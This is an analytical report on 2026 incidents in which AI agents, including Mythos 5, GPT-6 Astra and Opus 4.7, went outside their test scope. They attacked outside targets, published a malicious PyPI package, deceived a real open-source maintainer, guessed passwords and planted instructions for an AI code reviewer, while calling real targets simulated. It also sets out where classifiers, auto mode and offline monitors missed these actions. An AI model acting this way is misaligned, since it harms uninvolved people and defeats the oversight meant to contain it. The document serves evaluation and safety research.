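| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
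| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 variant trained to reward hack | Not reported | Not reported | 38% |

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did worse than its other production models across all the replications, but its figures support this only for the capture-the-flag scenario. Sonnet 4.6, an older model, tried to cross the sandbox boundary more often than Mythos 5, and every production model scored zero in the Hugging Face scenario. The gap between Mythos 5 and the newer models in the capture-the-flag scenario is much too large to be due to chance. With 150 runs, the 95% interval is 75 to 87% for Mythos 5, 24 to 39% for Opus 5 and 26 to 41% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are too close to rank.

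The absence of attacks by production models in the Hugging Face scenario is only partly reassuring. Anthropic's interval for the variant, roughly 26 to 52%, is consistent with about 50 runs. If each production model had a similar number, a true attack rate of up to about 7% would be compatible with seeing no attacks. The prompt also told the agent that exploiting an unrelated vulnerability would not count as a solution, which gave it less reason to attack. Anthropic tested its own models, so the results don't show how OpenAI's would have behaved.

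The ordinary version of Opus 4.8 never attacked outsiders, so the variant's result supports the idea that learning to exploit flawed grading can make a model more willing to do so. Anthropic suspects, but has not confirmed, that reward hacking is also the main reason its production models differ in the sandbox scenario.

### Reading a rate that the auditor tried to raise

When AISI ran Mythos 5 on a live network in July, 21% of its runs contained an unsanctioned action of any severity. Its simulated rate of 82% is higher at least partly because Anthropic made every task impossible and had an auditor looking for misconduct, so that figure does not mean the model attacks someone in four out of five tasks.

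The rate from such a test applies only to the situation the testers created. Estimating how often a model would overstep in ordinary use also requires knowing how often that situation arises, which Anthropic says it does not know. If one task in 1,000 were impossible and came with an open connection that nobody intended, a model that attacks in 33% of such cases would attack in about one task in 3,000, not counting other situations that might lead it to overstep. If the situation arose ten times as often, there would be ten times as many attacks, but the test result would be the same.

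Repeated attempts by the auditor further raise the share of runs in which a model oversteps. Suppose one model oversteps in 5% of attempts and another in 1%, and the auditor rolls back and retries until it has made ten attempts in each run. If the attempts are independent, the first model will overstep at least once in 40% of runs (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and the second in about 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰), so the difference between them shrinks from fivefold to about fourfold. It shrinks much more at higher rates: models that overstep in 50% and 20% of attempts would do so at least once in 99.9% and 89% of runs. This effect was probably small in AISI's test, because the auditor rolled back only occasionally.

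Auditors also differ in skill. *ANCHOR* (2026) compares Petri with another automated auditor in tests of harmful behaviour. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 13.0 for harm and risk under Petri and 82.1 under the other auditor. Part of the gap may come from the set-up, since the second auditor tested agents that used real tools, while Petri simulated them. But giving Petri the same tasks and role-play instructions, along with a stronger model as its auditor, did not raise the score. For *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), researchers gave some Petri auditors extra resources, such as a real codebase, and found that the context an auditor receives can also affect what it elicits.

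Comparing models within one test avoids much of this trouble if they all face the same scenarios, auditor and judge, and therefore the same pressure. If the judge misses one attack in five for every model, each measured rate falls by a fifth, but the ratios between the rates stay the same. Anthropic is therefore more confident in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates. It still doubts that its replications rank its models in exactly the right order, because the results depend on details of the auditor.

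A comparison can also be unfair. If testers develop scenarios while watching one model, the scenarios will suit that model's weaknesses. AISI chose its ten worst scenarios based on GPT-6 Astra's behavior in early tests. If those ten are part of the full set of 100, leaving them out would lower the model's rate only from 29% to about 27%, so this choice does not explain the gap with GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge may also interpret some models more accurately than others. AISI's tools, for example, were better at interpreting the models that came before GPT-6 Astra. Finally, one model may detect the simulation more often and behave differently as a result, which AISI thinks may account for some of the increase.

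Comparing models across different tests is even riskier. Anthropic's 82% for Mythos 5 includes runs in which the agent only faked an identity, while AISI's 29% for GPT-6 Astra counts only runs in which the agent tried to deliver malicious code. The two tests also used different scenarios and different versions of the simulator, so the figures don't belong on one scale.

Even how two models rank can change from one test to another. GPT-6 Astra attacked far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's test, yet OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, the newer model, as better at staying within its authorised scope. That judgement is based partly on a test that used some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI planted a second flag in the systems around each task, which an agent could reach only by attacking something outside its assignment. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6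 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the second flag in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

The results do not contradict each other, because the agents faced different temptations. OpenAI's agents could attack a service that was part of the test, whereas AISI's looked for an outside project whose maintainer they could deceive. OpenAI also penalises cheating during training, which may teach a model to leave test infrastructure alone but not people outside the test. Neither test was designed to check this explanation. OpenAI cautions that its result of zero provides limited evidence about other tasks. The pattern was similar in Anthropic's scenarios, where Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the sandbox boundary but took severely harmful actions in a third of its capture-the-flag runs.

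Testers can get closer to ordinary use by replacing the auditor's invented scenarios with real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had each model redo the final turn with simulated tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking, 34 times for GPT-6 Astra (0.063%) and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%). The simulation was fairly convincing. When another model had to pick the real transcript from a pair, it chose GPT-6 Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, and 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

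These rates are lower than AISI's by a factor of about 460 for GPT-6 Astra and about 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A likely reason is that nobody had designed the tasks to provoke misconduct. The lower rates are better evidence of how often a model oversteps in this kind of work, but a sample of ordinary tasks can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model launched a serious attack once in 100,000 such tasks, a sample of this size would probably miss it. An auditor that seeks out the conditions for an attack can find it in a few hundred runs, but those runs don't show how often the conditions occur.

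## Whether the agent takes its surroundings for real

Several of the agents that attacked outsiders in 2026 described their targets as part of the exercise. Such an agent may have made an honest mistake, in which case better information should stop it. It may also have adopted that belief because it allowed the agent to continue, in which case it would explain away better information too. Similarly, an agent may leave outsiders alone because it respects its limits, or because it has noticed that someone is checking whether it does.

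Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, or stated belief, that it is being tested. An agent that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack more freely than it would on a real network, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. The model may also look safer than it is if the agent holds back because it suspects its alignment is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore measured these two suspicions separately.

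### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

In its September assessment, Anthropic examined the run in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, starting with the agent's chain of thought. After reaching the real internet, the agent mostly called it a simulation. When PyPI's bot protection got in its way, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". One action later, it wrote that publishing to the real PyPI would be an unacceptable supply-chain attack, then decided it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated. When security companies' scanners installed the package, the agent took them for scripted parts of the exercise.

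A model's chain of thought does not include everything that influences it, so the researchers tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the signs it had dismissed. They showed separate instances of the model each output from the run in isolation and asked whether it came from a real system. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the run, the agent had clearly judged only three outputs (about 1%) to be real. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

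Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the agent read evidence selectively, in a way that justified continuing with the task. The comparison is not entirely even, because the separate instances had to answer a question that the agent was not asked during the run. But this can't account for much of the gap, because when the agent did classify an output, it nearly always called it simulated.

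The separate instances also saw the outputs without the preceding context, and the original prompt had falsely told the agent that it was in a simulation without internet access. The agent therefore had good reason to doubt the first signs that its surroundings were real, but that doubt should have weakened as the signs accumulated. Suppose the prompt justified odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each output was twice as likely to come from the real internet as from a simulation. By Bayes' rule, each independent output would double the odds that the internet was real, so ten would multiply them by 1,024, to about 10 to 1. The agent saw far more than ten such outputs, though many were not independent of each other.

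This arithmetic doesn't apply to a belief in a perfect replica, because a perfect replica would produce the same outputs as the real internet. The internal research model, which attacked a stranger's systems after its target shut down, reached a belief of this kind. It deliberated for roughly 50,000 tokens and found evidence on both sides, such as genuine security certificates and implausibly fast replies. It judged that 31% of the evidence pointed to a real environment, while a separate instance put the share at 66%. In replays of the deliberation, the model concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation, so the mistake was not a fluke of one run.

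### What it said when asked

Anthropic also paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the agent committed to publishing the package, about 88% of the answers acknowledged that they might. The figure had fallen to about 15% by action 250, and it was near zero when the agent published the package around action 1,400. The evidence can't explain this decline, because by then the agent had gathered more evidence that its surroundings were real. After the scaffolding replaced the transcript with a summary for the second time, the figure rose to about 40%. Anthropic concludes that the accumulated context had biased the model's reading of its situation.

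The answers also depended on who the model was told would see them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% when the researchers described the question as private and hidden from the operators. When it acknowledged possible harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it retracted that answer 56% of the time and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or narrowed its actions only 7% of the time. In one exchange, it put the probability that its target was real at 5%, but when asked why it was proceeding anyway, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

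When an agent's answers contradict each other, at least one of them was not an honest report of what it believed, but the contradiction doesn't reveal which one. Answers also depend on wording, and an open question about what is going on often gets a different answer from a direct question about the internet connection. Questioning can also put a thought into the transcript that the agent would not have had on its own, so an answer given during a pause may not describe what the agent was thinking while it acted.

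### Changing the evidence

Resampling avoids relying on the model's account of itself. Anthropic replayed the run from two points, when the agent was still exploring and when it was about to commit to the attack. The researchers edited the outputs the agent had just received to include stronger signs that the internet was real or simulated, then let it continue for five turns.

At the point of commitment, the agent wrote that its target might be real in about 11% of replays without signs of reality and 88% of replays with them. It acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays in both cases. At the earlier point, it acted outside its sandbox in roughly 74 to 89% of replays, with no significant difference between the versions. In one replay, the agent noted that the package index looked real or was a very complete simulation, and proceeded "regardless".

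The agent changed course only when the researchers added a line to one output stating unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. It then never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. This is the best evidence that Mythos 5 did not simply disregard harm to real people. But operators can't count on such a line, because real websites don't normally include one.

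The internal research model responded in a similar way. When the researchers replayed the moment when it had recognised a real company and stopped, it stopped again within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never stopped when they made the company look fictional, and it always stopped when they started its reasoning with a statement that the company was real.

If the agent had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would have a 92% chance of stopping at some point in 450 actions (1 − 0.945⁴⁵). If the chances are closely linked, an agent that continues through one stretch may continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth, and even an agent that eventually stops can do a lot of damage first.

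In resampling, edited outputs and simulated replies may not match what the agent would have encountered. A replay that starts late also includes everything the agent had already done, and some of the misconduct may come from the agent continuing that course. As in simulated tests, comparisons between versions are more reliable than any single misconduct rate.

### Reading internal activations

The remaining method examines the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes the next token, rather than its words. Anthropic used a tool called a template lens to compare these numbers with the average pattern that precedes a given word in a large body of text. When Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, it wrote no hedges such as "probably" or "perhaps", but the patterns for such words appeared at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text.

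A second tool, the natural language autoencoder, translates activations into a paragraph of English. The agent explicitly called its surroundings simulated in 234 actions, and for 44 of these (19%) the translation indicated that the surroundings were real. The researchers also applied the tool to 2,430 answers in which the model had called its actions harmless. For 103 of these (4%), the translations repeatedly described rationalisation, such as building a justification for continuing.

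These results might reflect unspoken doubt, but the evidence is weak. The autoencoder can produce false descriptions, and the lens scores only one word at a time. The descriptions of rationalisation may also refer only to the text, since a model arguing that its target is simulated is writing a justification. Anthropic treats these readings as inconclusive on their own and puts more trust in the chain of thought and the follow-up answers, which researchers have more experience with.

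### AISI's investigation

In the AISI test that involved the attack on the open-source project, Mythos 5 reasoned at one point that "GitHub is genuinely real", iTnews reported, but it still treated the project's developers as part of the exercise. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes another passage in which the agent decided that the consequences were "genuine" and carried on.

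Järviniemi and colleagues published their study of this run in October. They replayed the run from just before the agent submitted its malicious change, adding up to 16 details about the real maintainer to the agent's summary. From each version of the summary, they either let the agent continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools or asked it about the maintainer. They ran 225 continuations for each of ten models, 25 at each of nine levels of detail.

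Once it was given about four details, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its rate of attack did not fall.

Three other Anthropic models (Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) and two from OpenAI (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) showed the same gap as Mythos 5. They frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said the attack would harm real people. Of the seven models in the main comparison, only Opus 5.5 never attacked. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap. The models other than Mythos 5 were continuing an attack they had not started, so these replays are weaker evidence of what they would start on their own.

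Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good conduct may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. A question about harm makes the model consider harm, but nothing in the task does. When models attacked, they explicitly reasoned about real-world harm in only 11 to 57% of runs, depending on the model. In some attacks the model first argued that the harm wasn't real, and in many it didn't consider harm at all. A test that only asks a model what it would do will miss both kinds of attack.

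The researchers catalogued 15 invalid arguments models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used these more than any other model they compared. It cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in 90% of its answers and the maintainer's public mention of such tools in 83%, though both are common among human developers. In 21%, it pointed out that the project matched the theme of the exercise, although it had found the project by searching for words from that theme. In 12%, it treated a clock showing 2026, the correct year, as a sign that the world was fake.

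Järviniemi and colleagues see "motivated reasoning" in these errors, their term for what Anthropic calls biased reasoning. Mythos 5 made more of them than less capable Anthropic models, so a general lack of ability does not explain them, and every error favoured continuing. This one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real. A model that said so didn't need a bad argument, and a model that had honestly reached the wrong conclusion would also defend only that conclusion. There is stronger evidence in the runs where the summary contained all 16 details. Mythos 5 became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as it went on with the task, although nothing it had learned supported this.

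To see how widespread the behaviour was, the researchers ran eight models through the 100 simulated scenarios that AISI had used to test GPT-6 Astra. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, the main reason it gave when it did not, and how often it stated that the results of its commands were fabricated.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so | Called its results fabricated |
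|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |

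Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5's result is less reassuring. It mostly refrained because it met or expected obstacles, such as being unable to open an account, and it might attack where the obstacles are smaller. These reasons are only indicative, since many transcripts contained more than one. Opus 4.8's rate may be too low, because it filled its context window before the test ended in 153 of its 200 runs.

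### Anthropic's assessment of the same transcripts

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers all nine runs in which Mythos 5 overstepped. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports what Anthropic found in the eight less serious runs. In six of them, the agent repeatedly tried to guess the evaluation computer's password. In five, it expected an AI to review its code and tried to plant instructions for the reviewer. It also published a fake payment page to spread malware and tried to log in to a real developer's GitHub account.

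Anthropic called the behaviour severe, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026). XenoSpectrum reports that the company considers the attack on the open-source project about as serious as the PyPI attack, though the agent strayed somewhat less from the task because it had tried permitted methods first.

AISI found, and XenoSpectrum also reported, that the agent tried to attack the intended route into the range in seven of the ten Mythos 5 runs where the faulty prompt put that route off limits. The route was inside the simulation, so these attempts had nothing to do with whether the agent took its surroundings for real. The agent may have guessed correctly that the prompt was wrong, but it acted on its own guess about what the testers wanted instead of the limit they had written down.

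### Does an attack count if the agent calls its target simulated?

In July, Anthropic took the agents' talk of a simulation more or less at face value, which is why it first saw its incidents mainly as operational failures. To excuse an agent on these grounds, one has to accept that:

- it believed what it wrote;
- the evidence made that belief reasonable;
- it attacked because of the belief;
- the attack would have been acceptable had the belief been true.

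Whether the agents believed what they wrote is still unsettled. In September, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about belief based on the model's own words. It found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, and the model's answers varied so much with the question that there may be no single underlying belief.

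The claim that the belief was reasonable is the weakest. The prompt gave Anthropic's agents a fair reason to expect a simulation at first, but it does not justify treating nearly every later sign of reality as part of the simulation, or the arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued. This poor reasoning was the main reason for Anthropic's September revision, which attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, meaning a readiness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. Belief in a simulation does not excuse Opus 4.7, which accepted that its target was real and wrongly assumed that it had permission.

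The evidence is mixed on whether the agents attacked because they believed their surroundings weren't real. Both of Anthropic's agents left a target alone once a plain statement established that it was real, so the belief did matter. Weaker signs changed what Mythos 5 said but not what it did. In AISI's replays, it kept attacking even when it could say that a real person would suffer, so the mistaken belief was at most part of the cause.

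People are most likely to disagree about the last assumption. A human trainee who attacks a fictional bystander in a cyber range harms nobody, and security exercises are built to be attacked. But limits on scope also apply inside a simulation, and GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks were outside its assignment whether or not it believed the maintainer was real. Anthropic objects to the inference that aggressive actions are acceptable in a simulation, because models may not be able to tell a simulation from reality. The safety of an agent that makes this inference depends on how well it judges its surroundings, and agents repeatedly misjudged theirs in 2026.

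Simulated tests make the problem harder because an agent that thinks its surroundings are simulated is right. In Anthropic's replication of the incidents, Mythos 5 treated everything as simulated in 76% of the runs in which it did severe harm. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after saying that the environment was simulated. The models may sometimes have had good reason to think so, since another model writes the simulated people's messages, and those messages can sound artificial. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying its results to the real world.

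Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model says it is in a simulation. Their main reason is that models also say this when it is false. Besides the incidents, they cite OpenAI's finding that such statements appeared in 0.76% of its internal traffic from actual use, though few of the tasks in that traffic would have offered anything to attack.

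These positions are compatible because what a model is disposed to do is separate from how often it will do it. An agent that attacks a target it suspects is simulated shows that it will attack when it has that suspicion. How often it would attack a real target also depends on how often it mistakes a real system for a fake one, which the simulation cannot measure. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is therefore good evidence of a disposition but poor evidence of a real-world rate. The result is still useful despite the 89%, because an agent that so readily suspects fabrication might also suspect it when the system is real.

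### Why newer models behave better

Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5 in both organisations' tests. Anthropic thinks better training accounts for at least part of the improvement. It ran its production models five times through each of 12 scenarios designed to elicit biased reasoning, and had another model score the severity of the bias from 1 to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, Opus 5 about 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6.

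Most of the older models scored worse than Mythos 5, averaging roughly 4.5 to 5.9, so biased reasoning can't fully explain why Mythos 5 did so badly. Mythos 5 was also more capable, and Järviniemi and colleagues think rising capability may partly explain rising attack rates, since some weaker models stopped mainly because of practical obstacles.

The most direct evidence for the training explanation comes from Anthropic's comparison of two versions of Mythos 5 that started from the same half-trained copy. The released version averaged about 4.1 for biased reasoning, while a version with more training in respecting limits averaged about 2.8. Anthropic has not found a root cause for the bias, but it suspects that training in simulated environments inclines models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused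 reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that a website was fake.

AISI's researchers offer evaluation awareness as a rival explanation. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs through the 100 scenarios, whereas Anthropic's later models did so much more often. When the researchers asked afterwards what the test was for, Mythos 5 identified alignment as at least part of the purpose in 45% of its answers, also less often than the later models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) had also distinguished between a model's ability to tell tests from real use and its tendency to do so. The distinction matters because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

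In the replays of the July attack, this kind of awareness generally led models to leave the maintainer alone, and Järviniemi and colleagues think it may partly explain Opus 5.5's clean record. Their results cannot separate its effect from that of better alignment, and they do not claim that it explains the whole improvement. Both explanations could be true, since training that rewards a model for accepting that a task is impossible might make it more careful and also teach it to recognize such tests. The comparison between the two versions of Mythos 5 took place in simulated scenarios, so it does not rule out awareness as an explanation.

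Replaying real incidents can help because the agent sees outputs from the actual internet instead of simulated ones. Anthropic replayed the moment when Mythos 5 committed to its PyPI attack and sampled one turn from each model. Mythos 5 declined to proceed about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% and Opus 5 always. That favours the training explanation, although the newer models could still have suspected a test. The improvement was uneven. When the researchers replayed the moment when the internal research model began attacking its target's neighbours, Mythos 5.1 declined about 75% of the time and Opus 5 almost never declined.

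## Detecting unsanctioned actions

Even Anthropic's newer models sometimes continued an attack when researchers replayed the 2026 incidents, so testers need a way to detect unsanctioned actions. They can monitor the network traffic leaving the test environment, review each step as the agent takes it, or search the transcripts later. A later search can find actions that the live checks missed, but it happens too late to stop the run.

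### Network traffic

A network monitor checks connection records, which list the machine, the address it contacted, the time, the method and the amount of data it sent. It raises an alarm when traffic breaks a rule or departs from the usual pattern. Because most web traffic is encrypted, the records usually show that a machine contacted a website but not what it did there.

On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through the anonymity network Tor. The traffic showed only that something was wrong, and staff had to review the agent's activity to find out what. The team running the evaluation began that review within minutes, AISI reports, and soon found the malicious change the agent had proposed to the open-source project. AISI then stopped all related evaluations and cut off internal access to its most capable models.

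The unsanctioned activity had been going on for three days when the alert came. The alert came from general security monitoring, which was not designed to watch evaluations. Mythos 5 carried out its main attack on GitHub, where agents can also download tools, so the traffic records probably did little to distinguish its false identities and malicious code from permitted use. Its use of Tor was unusual enough to stand out, but was incidental to the attack. If GitHub's restrictions had not hindered the agent, the alert might have come later or not at all.

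Network monitoring is more useful when testers intend the environment to be sealed, because any outside connection then indicates a fault. In Anthropic's incidents, a single outside connection should have raised an alarm, but nobody was watching for them, and the internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 outside targets. Anthropic accepts that it and Irregular could have reviewed the network logs and transcripts more thoroughly.

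When a contractor runs the test environment, it can see the traffic, while the developer, whose servers usually run the model, can see the model's reasoning and commands. Both may miss an unsanctioned action because each sees only part of the evidence.

An alert is also useful only if someone acts on it. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and agents broke into Hugging Face about two weeks later.

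### Live review of each step

A live monitor examines the command an agent is about to run, often along with the agent's reasoning and earlier steps. The monitor can be a fixed set of rules or another AI model. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one frontier AI agent typically reviews another's actions and reasoning, alongside ordinary network monitoring.

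A monitor needs the scope of the exercise because the same command can be permitted against one machine and unsanctioned against another. Anthropic asks outside evaluators to give their monitors this information and to run them continuously over the model's thinking, actions and network activity. If a run goes outside its scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise.

Before the incidents, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterward. In August it introduced a classifier that checks for aggressive probing of a test environment, attempts to escape it and unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI now also monitors its evaluations as they run.

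Anthropic also tested whether its existing safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The table gives the share of the agent's actions or turns that each safeguard flagged in the transcripts.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 66% | 55% | 7% |
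| Offline monitor | About 1% | About 50% during the attack | Caught the incident; share not reported |
| Offline monitor without the model's reasoning | About 50% | Not reported | No flags |

The cyber classifiers stop the public from using models such as Claude Fable 5 for hacking. They reacted within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise, so the researchers also scored the agents' actions separately. A single flag is enough to end a session, so these classifiers would have stopped all three runs. But many of the flagged turns came before the agent reached the internet, while it was still doing its assigned work. The classifiers detect hacking whether or not it is in scope, and would have ended a run that stayed in scope just as quickly. A figure of 40% therefore doesn't measure how well they recognise unsanctioned actions.

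Auto mode is a setting in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which a classifier checks each proposed action and refuses those that match a rule. The agent is told why an action was refused and can try something else, so its reaction matters as much as the classifier's catch rate. In a limited number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company after a refusal. Mythos 5 often tried similar actions, which the classifier also refused. After three refusals in a row, auto mode asks the user what to do, but a test that runs overnight may have no user to answer.

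Anthropic concludes that auto mode would have stopped the Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 attacks but might not have prevented harm by the internal research model. That model rarely resumed its attack after a refusal, but the classifier refused only 7% of its actions. Anthropic suggests that the run looked unusually similar to an ordinary capture-the-flag task, which the classifier's instructions allowed. Any monitor of security tests faces this problem, because most of an agent's actions in these tests would be alarming elsewhere.

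The offline monitor reads transcripts after the agent has acted, so it can't block anything. Opus 4.8 reviews the actions first, and a second filter narrows what it flags. Anthropic designed this system mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, but also unusually reckless behaviour. If the 1% flag rate for Mythos 5 applies to its whole run of nearly 1,900 actions, the monitor raised about 19 flags. Anthropic still thinks the monitor would probably have missed the incident. A few flags spread over a long run may be hard to distinguish from false alarms.

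A model's own account of its situation can mislead a monitor that reads it, as Järviniemi and colleagues also point out. But hiding the reasoning from the monitor would not always work. The monitor caught the internal research model only because the model's reasoning identified the harm it was causing. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged nothing, possibly because the commands and their results did not make the harm clear. Testers could review each run both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either review flags a problem, though this would require more computing and produce more false alarms.

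Anthropic reports that its new blocking classifier reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents, but gives no percentage. It built the classifier in response to the same incidents, so they are a fairly easy test. Anthropic would learn more by testing the classifier on incidents its designers had not seen, or by having people deliberately look for weaknesses. A team at AISI looks for such weaknesses in the internal monitors of frontier AI companies.

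According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. AISI also reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening in the models it tests before release. The share of unsanctioned actions that a monitor catches with one model may therefore not hold for its successor.

Anthropic's figures also come only from runs that went wrong, so they do not show how often each safeguard would interrupt a run that was going well. Even a small error rate matters when runs are long. AISI's 122 runs averaged about 1,745 messages each. If a monitor wrongly flagged one message in 1,000 and ended the run each time, it would cut short 83% of well-behaved runs of that length (1 − 0.999¹⁷⁴⁵). To bring that below 2%, it could wrongly flag only about one message in 100,000. A monitor that only alerts a person can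 have a higher error rate, but at one in 1,000 it would have produced more than 200 false alerts over the 122 runs, and staff who see that many may start to ignore them.

### Searching transcripts afterwards

Evaluators produce too many transcripts for people to read them all. The American testing centre found it infeasible to have people check every transcript for cheating, so it built a system in which language models do much of the searching, according to NIST.

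AISI worked with Meridian Labs on an open-source tool for detecting unsanctioned actions. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* explains that users search transcripts with "scanners", which either match patterns or ask a language model to judge what happened. A pattern scanner might look for network addresses outside the exercise. It takes little compute and gives consistent results, but it finds only what its designer specified. A scanner based on a language model can look for less definite behaviour, such as an attempt to deceive a stranger, but it can misread the transcript. Users can test either kind on examples that people have already labelled to measure how much it misses and how often it raises a false alarm. The tool can also process transcripts that are too long for a model to read at once or that include compaction.

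After a transcript is flagged, a person still has to interpret dozens of pages. In October 2026, AISI introduced another open-source tool, Transect, which helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide what to examine closely and check their interpretation against the transcript.

After the July alert, AISI reviewed all 122 runs using automated scanning and expert reading. The first results took hours and the rest took days. It also began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that it might have missed. The audit is large because open internet access had been standard in the institute's cyber tests.

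On 21 July, four days before the unsanctioned activity began, AISI wrote that staff manually reviewed transcripts for all its published capability evaluations. It said that, to the best of its knowledge, no model had cheated undetected in the reported results, but acknowledged that this claim had limits. The review was meant to ensure that cheating had not inflated the scores, so a reviewer checking the successes could overlook an agent that deceived a stranger and still failed its task.

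Anthropic's search shows that the choice of transcripts can matter as much as the quality of the scanner. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, and had found three incidents by the following day. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which it believed the model could have obtained internet access. To work quickly, it used an AI agent to search the records, and the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that were also connected to the internet. Staff found this set in August while gathering material for METR's independent investigation. They scanned it and found a fourth incident, from January.

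Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, along with many evaluations outside cybersecurity and records from training. An initial filter looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed.

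Narrowing the pool this way saves computing and limits false alarms. If the second stage wrongly flagged one transcript in 1,000, people would have about 9,200 to check. Without the first stage, they would have 481,000. But the second stage can't recover transcripts that the first stage discards.

The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding all four is a useful check, but it is weak evidence that the search misses little, because by the Wilson method it is compatible with a search that finds only about half of such incidents. The known cases may also be easier to find than unknown ones, since Anthropic had already caught them once. The result also does not rule out less serious cases, such as the real forms that Claude submitted on websites.

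The other weakness of a later search is the delay. Anthropic found the January incident about seven months after it happened, too late to stop it. It has since extended its offline monitoring to nearly all internal use of its agents, which should shorten the delay, and it now runs an additional classifier to detect incidents like these.

### How many runs it takes to see a rare action

Monitors and searches can find an unsanctioned action only if one occurs during the test. In Anthropic's first review, six of 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. If a new model had the same rate and its runs were independent, the chance of seeing at least one break-in in 1,000 test runs would be

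1 − (1 − 1/23,500)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4%.

The evaluators would have a 96% chance of seeing no break-in, however carefully they read the transcripts. If their monitor caught only half of all break-ins, their chance of noticing one would fall from 4% to about 2%.

| Test runs | Chance of at least one break-in at 1 in 23,500 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% |
| 5,000 | 19% |
| 16,300 | 50% |
| 70,400 | 95% |

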